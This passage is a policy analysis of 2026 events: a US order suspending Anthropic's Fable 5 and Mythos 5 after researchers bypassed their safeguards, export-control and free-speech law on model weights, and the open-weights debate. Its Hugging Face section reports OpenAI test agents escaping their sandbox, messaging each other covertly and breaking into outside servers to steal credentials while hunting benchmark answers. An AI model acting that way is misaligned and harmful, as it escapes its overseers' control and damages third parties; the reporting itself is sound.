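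Choosing who gets access by the number of people an attack could affect has a similar weakness. It favours software that millions share, which is sensible when access is scarce, but it leaves out a town's water company running old, custom-written programs that no vendor's patch will fix. The order mentions rural hospitals and local utilities, which suggests that officials saw the problem, but it offers help only where an agency considers it appropriate and, for grants, where money is available.

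The October programme addresses part of the objection. It has published criteria, accepts applications from individuals, lets smaller testing firms submit alternative proof and allows rejected applicants to reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still judges the applications and can withdraw access, and it also sells the service it is rationing. At launch, it had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its reasons and hear appeals, and would resemble the neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021 for early access to models.

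The executive order would give the government more say in who gets access. Officials can take a wider view of national risk than a company can, and they are accountable to voters, though only to American voters. A European grid operator seeking Specialized Access needs a favourable review from an American company working with the US government, even though an attack on its network would mostly harm people outside the United States.

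## The US order of June 2026 that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. The order applied to hosted models, but it raised the question of whether the government could also stop a company from publishing weights.

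### The shutdown

The order followed a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to report that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

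Both models remained available, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

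Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered foreign tourists in New York, the British government and some of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

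### Two accounts of the bypass

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

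In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order disproportionate to a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all releases of leading models, because no developer could make safeguards perfect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this view, since it had just launched its most important product and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

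The government's reasons are known mainly from officials' remarks and accounts of the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Lutnick's fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller defence by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

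Anthropic and US officials were partly assessing different risks. Anthropic compared what the bypass allowed with what people could already do, and found no marginal risk. Officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards, and may have seen a small failure as a sign that a larger one would follow. Anthropic's tests do not rule out a larger failure, and the company expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

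The evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, though Anthropic had given her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

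That finding is awkward for the department. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the same centre.

Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. Christakis, in *The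 Anthropic episode*, accepted that the government might have had a legitimate security concern and rejected the idea that it had deliberately aimed a "kill switch" at Europe.

The order is less likely to have been a simple vendetta against Anthropic, because the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited them to a small group of partners. However, OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, whereas Anthropic lost a product that people were already using.

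### How the order ended

Negotiations began almost at once, while pressure on Commerce grew from Congress and from customers.

| Date in June | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publish a letter supporting Anthropic |
| 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 | Four members of Congress, two from each party, ask Lutnick to explain the order |
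| 23 | A legal technology company that used Fable sues the government |
| 26 | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 | Commerce withdraws the order, and Fable returns the next day |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's partial clearance exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

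Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable. This makes sense if Commerce trusted checks on users more than filters on requests. The government also now decided who could have vetted access, which had been Anthropic's decision two weeks earlier. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos when the order ended.

On 30 June, Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", following an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, he linked the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

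Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. By Anthropic's account, then, it mostly blocked routine defensive work that weaker models would still do.

Anthropic also made wider commitments. It would give officials earlier access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would tell the government about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for testing. Some of this continued existing work. The executive order of 2 June had invited developers to join a similar voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic expanded its cooperation while two of its products were under a government ban.

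Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would have given both sides a common basis for their arguments in June. But the companies writing it have a stake in the scores, and the first measure, like marginal risk, would fall as available models became more dangerous.

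### A private letter with worldwide reach

Commerce normally controls exports through public lists of goods and destinations. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

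Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick cited. One, in a regulation numbered section 744.22(b), lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

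The June letter was much broader than its predecessors. It applied to every country and every foreign person, even though the regulation concerns particular countries such as China and Russia. Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 export rule had covered only weights. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export.

The last step is the hardest to defend. Mayer Brown cites three Bureau of Industry and Security opinions from 2009 to 2014 that held that remote use of software is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such use under export control. This suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

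Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might respond. Although Fable users never see the weights, a rival could acquire some of the technology indirectly through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

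Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberattack tool, because export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This argument could justify blocking particular answers. But to justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

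Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the customer sued, before any court ruled, so the limits of the power remain uncertain. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

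### Could Commerce stop the publication of weights?

The legal case would be easier in one respect. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Before publication, Commerce could require a licence to send the weights to a foreign partner or to let a foreign employee handle them.

The obstacle is an exemption in section 734.7 of the export regulations. Technology falls outside the rules once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it, and *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that this automatically covers open-weight models. The exemption clearly helps people who share weights that are already online. It is less clear whether it would help a developer who received a letter the day before publication. Commerce could argue that the file was still unpublished and that posting it where foreigners could download it would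 be an export. The developer could answer that posting the file would publish it and so make it exempt.

Commerce did not have to settle this question in June, because Anthropic had no plans to publish the weights. Commerce might try to narrow the exemption by regulation, since the rules already treat some published encryption software differently.

The timing of an order would matter more for an open model than it did for Fable. Lutnick's letter came three days after the launch. By then, people would have downloaded an open model about 300,000 times at the rate they download gpt-oss-120b, and a letter could only make an American developer remove its official copy.

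Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model's weights are published, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The most likely chokepoints are companies rather than individual users, such as American cloud providers that run open models for foreign customers, or firms that sell the necessary chips. Controls on cloud providers again raise the question of whether remote use is an export. Chip controls have a firmer legal basis, but they act slowly and affect far more than one model.

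These controls have little effect on a foreign developer that does not depend on American suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, purportedly trained its GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If so, Commerce could not have stopped the release by sending the developer a letter or banning chip sales to it.

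### Whether weights are speech

A ban on publication would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without first obtaining a licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges sided with Bernstein, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

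The precedent is therefore limited. Weights also differ from the source code that programmers write and read, because training produces them and nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. In this respect they resemble object code, which the Bernstein panel did not rule on. But researchers publish weights, as they do data, to share results and let others examine them. Even if a court accepted that weights have some protection, it might still allow a restriction aimed at what they do rather than at any idea they express.

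Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This also makes sense for the government, because one successful lawsuit could end a system without them.

### What a licensing system would need

The Supreme Court described the main protections in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. Officials may hold back a film only for a short, fixed period before a court reviews the decision. The review must be quick, and the censor must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified.

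Applied to model weights, the Freedman rules would make publication the default unless danger is shown. A licensing system usually makes the applicant show that a product is safe. Under these rules, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, and release would be paused to give it time to do so. If the government had 30 days to test a model and a court had another 30 to rule, a harmless model would reach the public at most two months late. A dangerous model would stay private only if the government could prove its case in that time.

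The June order had none of these protections. It had no end date, Lutnick did not give the evidence behind it, and Anthropic had to ask for permission to resume. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce from much of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court, although a company can still argue that the department has exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Some necessary safeguards have little to do with speech. In their letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), the four members of Congress asked whether the capability that worried Commerce was unique to Anthropic or shared by open-weight models. They also asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. In a fair system, the government would answer these questions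 before restricting anything.

Anthropic also wanted a law, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a system would need simple exemptions for models far below the danger level, because large companies can more easily afford the staff to comply than small publishers of open weights can.

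By October, the administration had still not released its new framework for AI models, leaving it unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits and put protected expression at risk. Test questions may need to stay secret because they could reveal methods of attack, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who must apply, who decides and how to appeal.

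### What the off switch means for openness

Anthropic disabled both models within five hours of receiving the letter. No order could have disabled weights that people had already downloaded, a point the essayist adakonig makes in *The Wrong Lever*.

Supporters of restriction see this episode as the reason to keep the most capable models hosted. If Amazon had found a truly dangerous bypass, Anthropic could have stopped everyone from using it that evening. The company also repaired the safeguard for every user at once. If the weights had been public, people could have removed the safeguard themselves without needing a bypass.

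Opponents draw the opposite lesson, that a hosted model can disappear because of a mistake, a political quarrel or a threat that nobody explains to its users. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order taught foreign governments and businesses that relying on American AI is a risk, and that this would push them towards open models, many of them Chinese, over which Washington has less influence. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, calls this an old problem. Strict controls on satellites, encryption and other technologies encouraged buyers to find alternatives and other countries to develop them. But he also warns that loose controls let technology reach hostile states, and he sees no clearly right answer.

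Fable was down for more than 18 days, which is serious by commercial standards. A service with a 99.9 per cent uptime guarantee can be down for less than nine hours a year. Many customers lost less than this suggests, because they could switch to Opus 4.8. In a test of business documents reported by *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Fable had a rating of 1,587, Opus 4.8 had 1,356 and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, had 1,266. Under the usual formula for such ratings, GLM-5.2 would beat Fable about 14 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 about 37 per cent of the time. But the best replacement, Opus 4.8, was a hosted model from the same company, and the government could have restricted it too.

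The disagreement depends on which failure is more likely and more harmful. For a bank that uses AI to draft reports, a sudden shutdown is a much bigger risk than having its own copy of a model. A model that can write exploits for every major operating system could harm people who never chose to use it, so the ability to shut it down matters more. The June order strengthens the case for keeping an open model as a backup. It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights of a model like Mythos, since users can protect themselves from a shutdown with a less capable model.

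### How open-weight developers responded

Z.AI took advantage of the suspension to promote its own model, GLM-5.2. Late on 13 June its founder, Jie Tang, announced on X that the model was "Fully Open" and that frontier intelligence "Belongs to Everyone", according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Paying subscribers to Z.AI's coding service got the model that day, but the company didn't publish the weights until 16 June, according to noze's *GLM 5.2*. Documentation and test results followed a day later. The licence allowed almost any use.

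Graylin and Rosenwasser see the timing as a deliberate response to the order. The order can explain the announcement and perhaps its date, but Z.AI must have trained GLM-5.2 beforehand. Within a week, the model led the rankings of openly available models. Tang also predicted that an open-weight model would match Fable before the first quarter of 2027, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. If that proves right, withholding Fable's weights will have kept the public from downloading an equally capable model for well under a year.

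Others used the same argument. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on China's Qwen on 14 June. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. But demand for such models was already growing. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024, and for about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

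Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, appears to have made no comparable announcement that week. Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) shows that by August the company was offering GLM-5.2 to its customers without modification. A European company could therefore supply a Chinese model from its own servers without depending on an American developer. Mistral marked the model as deprecated on 29 September and recommended GLM-5.3 for new projects, but customers who preferred GLM-5.2 could download the weights and run it themselves.

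## July 2026: the Hugging Face breach, Kimi K3 and the US debate on restricting open weights

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had broken into its servers. The intruder turned out to be a group of closed OpenAI models, and Hugging Face had investigated the attack using GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had published a month before the disclosure. Also on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. The breach and the announcement both contributed to a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. By December the government had tightened its controls on chips but had not restricted published weights.

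### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

The breach began with an OpenAI test of how well several models could attack software. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said that to measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that protect its public products. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which became publicly available that month, and a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

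The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own inside isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. The agents also left messages for one another in Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, the people handling the crash did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

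OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets, ran their own code on dozens of its servers, and collected credentials for its databases and cloud services.

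Most of the agents already had the right answers by then. They had read ExploitGym's public code and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found each answer, so they kept looking for the intended solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents. It found that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it saw no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked its models to the breach the next day, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI was running the models and could monitor them, but it learned of the attack after Hugging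 Face did.

### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first sent the material to leading hosted models. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

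Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials in the log never left its systems. The company advised other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

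Others drew broader conclusions, using an incident caused by closed models to argue for open ones. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's announcement that the incident proved the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

The argument is strong for work like this, because Hugging Face needed a model that would read hostile code immediately, without sending its secrets to another company. But a hosted model can also read such code if the provider knows who is asking. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the hosted models were capable of the analysis, but the providers could not check that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, it might not have needed an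 open model.

But vetting takes time. Anthropic's later programme aims to decide on applications for defensive work within two days, while the agents' attack on outside systems lasted about four days. A company would have to apply before it knew it needed help, and its logs would still go to the provider. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, suggests that companies could attach technical proof of where their data came from, so that a provider could make a narrow exception. But an intruder who had taken over a company's systems might produce the same proof.

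The breach is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. Defenders in this position needed a competent model that did not refuse, and they already had one in GLM-5.2, which was good enough to read the log despite being well behind the leading American models at carrying out attacks. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model afterwards, which no developer can do with published weights. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Anyone could then run such an open model without refusals, as OpenAI did, but without OpenAI's attempt to isolate it.

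Restrictions on Chinese models would not have prevented the breach either. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that an American company ran the models on American chips in an American data centre. The government's voluntary review would not have caught the problem, because it applies shortly before release and OpenAI was still testing the models. Anthropic later reported that its own models had also got onto the internet and attacked three organisations.

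### Kimi K3

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Inkling. It uses only about 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, at a time, which reduces the computing it needs. Even so, Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The company said that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models it tested. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that it also ranked first on a public ranking of models for building web pages.

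Moonshot offered hosted access on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. It wanted the time to work out technical details with the companies that would run the model, and gave no safety reason for the delay. But it allowed two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test the model's hacking ability before the weights were public. The table shows results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

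| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for writing exploits, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
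| Attacks on that network completed in 10 attempts | No figure | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The testers stressed that Kimi K3 was well below the leading American models. Those models were closed, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. GLM-5.2 is a more relevant comparison for deciding whether to publish weights, because attackers could already download it. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average.

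The one completed attack suggests that Kimi K3 can break into small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to break into. The two institutes did not say what result would have made publication unacceptable, and they had no power to stop it. They tested only the model's hacking, not its biological capabilities.

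Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The licence requires any company that sells access to hosted models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially.

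### The accusation of distillation

In the week after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation but called covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade restrictions would be "on the table".

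Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the government's case technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable had probably appeared too late for Moonshot to distill it. The dates support Lambert, since Fable was available for three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot had access to Fable, because it published comparisons between the two models, but benchmarking requires far fewer answers than training. The company could still have used some of Fable's outputs late in training, or distilled an older American model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

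The distillation accusation against Moonshot gave officials a reason to act against Chinese developers without opposing open weights in general. The complaint was about how the company made its model, so it would be the same if Moonshot had kept the weights private. Proof of distillation would also be little help in judging how dangerous the model is, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer copied nothing.

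### Restricting a file that people already have

Officials had already considered restrictions in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four proposals, all of which opponents of regulation inside the administration had blocked. The first was to put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models. An executive order would have let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce also drafted rules under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

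By July 2026 some of the opponents had left. Semafor reported that a senior official had already signalled that the government might take further action on open models from China. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3, officials also discussed sanctions and limits on federal agencies' use of Chinese models.

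As the table shows, these measures would work by changing what law-abiding companies do with Kimi K3, but none could delete copies of the model.

| Measure | What it would do | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Restrict American exports to the developer | None directly |
| Security advisory | Warn companies about the risks | Some companies might stop using their copies |
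| Conditions on hosting | Make hosts guarantee security and pay for breaches | Many hosts would probably withdraw the model |
| Supply-chain rule | Bar American companies from hosting Chinese models | Commercial hosting would end, but private copies would still run |
| Sanctions | Forbid dealings with the developer | Large hosts could not sign the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires |
| Limits on government use | Tell agencies and contractors which models they may use | Agencies and contractors would have to switch models |

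Putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List can make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model, but it does not prohibit Americans from using models it has already released. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access to a developer's models, but the example of Z.AI suggests otherwise. Commerce had already listed the company under its former name, Zhipu, yet Hugging Face could still run GLM-5.2. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* adds that two popular coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, had built Zhipu models into their products.

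The rules on hosting would have more effect. Few organisations own 64 suitable chips, so most users of Kimi K3 would rent access from a cloud company, which the government can regulate. Commerce used its supply-chain powers in 2024 to ban the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to ban a category of Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. It could likewise target particular developers or a class of models. Such rules would be much harder to enforce for smaller models that run on one or two machines.

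Whether these restrictions would be worthwhile depends on what the government is trying to prevent. Some concerns are about American users. A model that runs on American servers does not send data to China, but it may still write insecure code. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Limits on hosting and government use could protect people from that risk. They would do almost nothing to stop criminals from using Kimi K3 to break into computers, because criminals can run the model abroad or ignore the rules.

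David Sacks saw the proposals as a threat to competition. He wrote that the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source rivals.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July a large group of technology companies published an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter does not mention China. Its signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic did not.

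On 27 July Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that the company had never called for one. The two sides agreed on more than the dispute suggested.

| Subject | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposed | Opposed |
| Benefits | Wider access, more competition and more control for customers | Agreed, though for competition only "at least for some use cases" |
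| Loss of control after release | A real risk, since altered versions are hard to trace or reverse | Agreed, and added that safeguards and monitoring are difficult |
| Safeguards | Outside researchers can find flaws and develop protections | Openness does not necessarily make this easier |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology |
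| Distillation | Protect ordinary uses and deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules | Agreed on targeted rules, and wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Testing | Evaluate models and tie protections to demonstrated harms | Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model |
| Chips | No proposal to restrict sales | Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China |

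Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That threat does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its armed forces. Amodei therefore wanted controls on chips and on large-scale distillation, which can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

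The second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. Amodei thought open weights could increase these risks. But he thought banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses. The same objection applies to most of the measures officials were discussing.

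The two sides disagreed mainly over who benefits when everyone has the same model. The signatories drew on the history of open-source software, where many people can find and repair a flaw. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a good example of an open model helping a defender. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Even in software, repairs can lag far behind discoveries, as the unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing showed. The signatories did not discuss biological weapons, which weakens their claim that openness may be one of the best routes to safety.

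The two sides also wanted different defaults. The signatories' position, which ties protections to "real and demonstrated harms", amounts to *publish unless danger is shown*. Amodei would require testing first and use the results to decide whether an open release is acceptable, but he did not say what should happen if they are inconclusive. If developers could still publish in that case, his default would be much the same as the signatories', with better evidence. If they could not, it would be *withhold unless safety is shown*.

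Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Anthropic competes directly with cheap open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Both companies publicly opposed a ban on all open weights, which would be compatible with seeking those restrictions. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that Anthropic's approach would spare American open models and exclude Chinese ones based on unproven accusations. Amodei did not propose excluding Chinese models, but he asked for unspecified policies to "deter" distillation while officials were threatening sanctions over it.

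### Testing every capable model

Mandatory testing had support beyond Anthropic. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every highly capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before companies can offer it in the United States. Regulators could withdraw a model if they found a new flaw. China already requires domestic and foreign developers to submit models for review before offering them to its public, although the review focuses on political content. The essay says the International Trade Commission, not national security officials, should handle copyright and trade-secret complaints. The commission can block imports that infringe American intellectual property.

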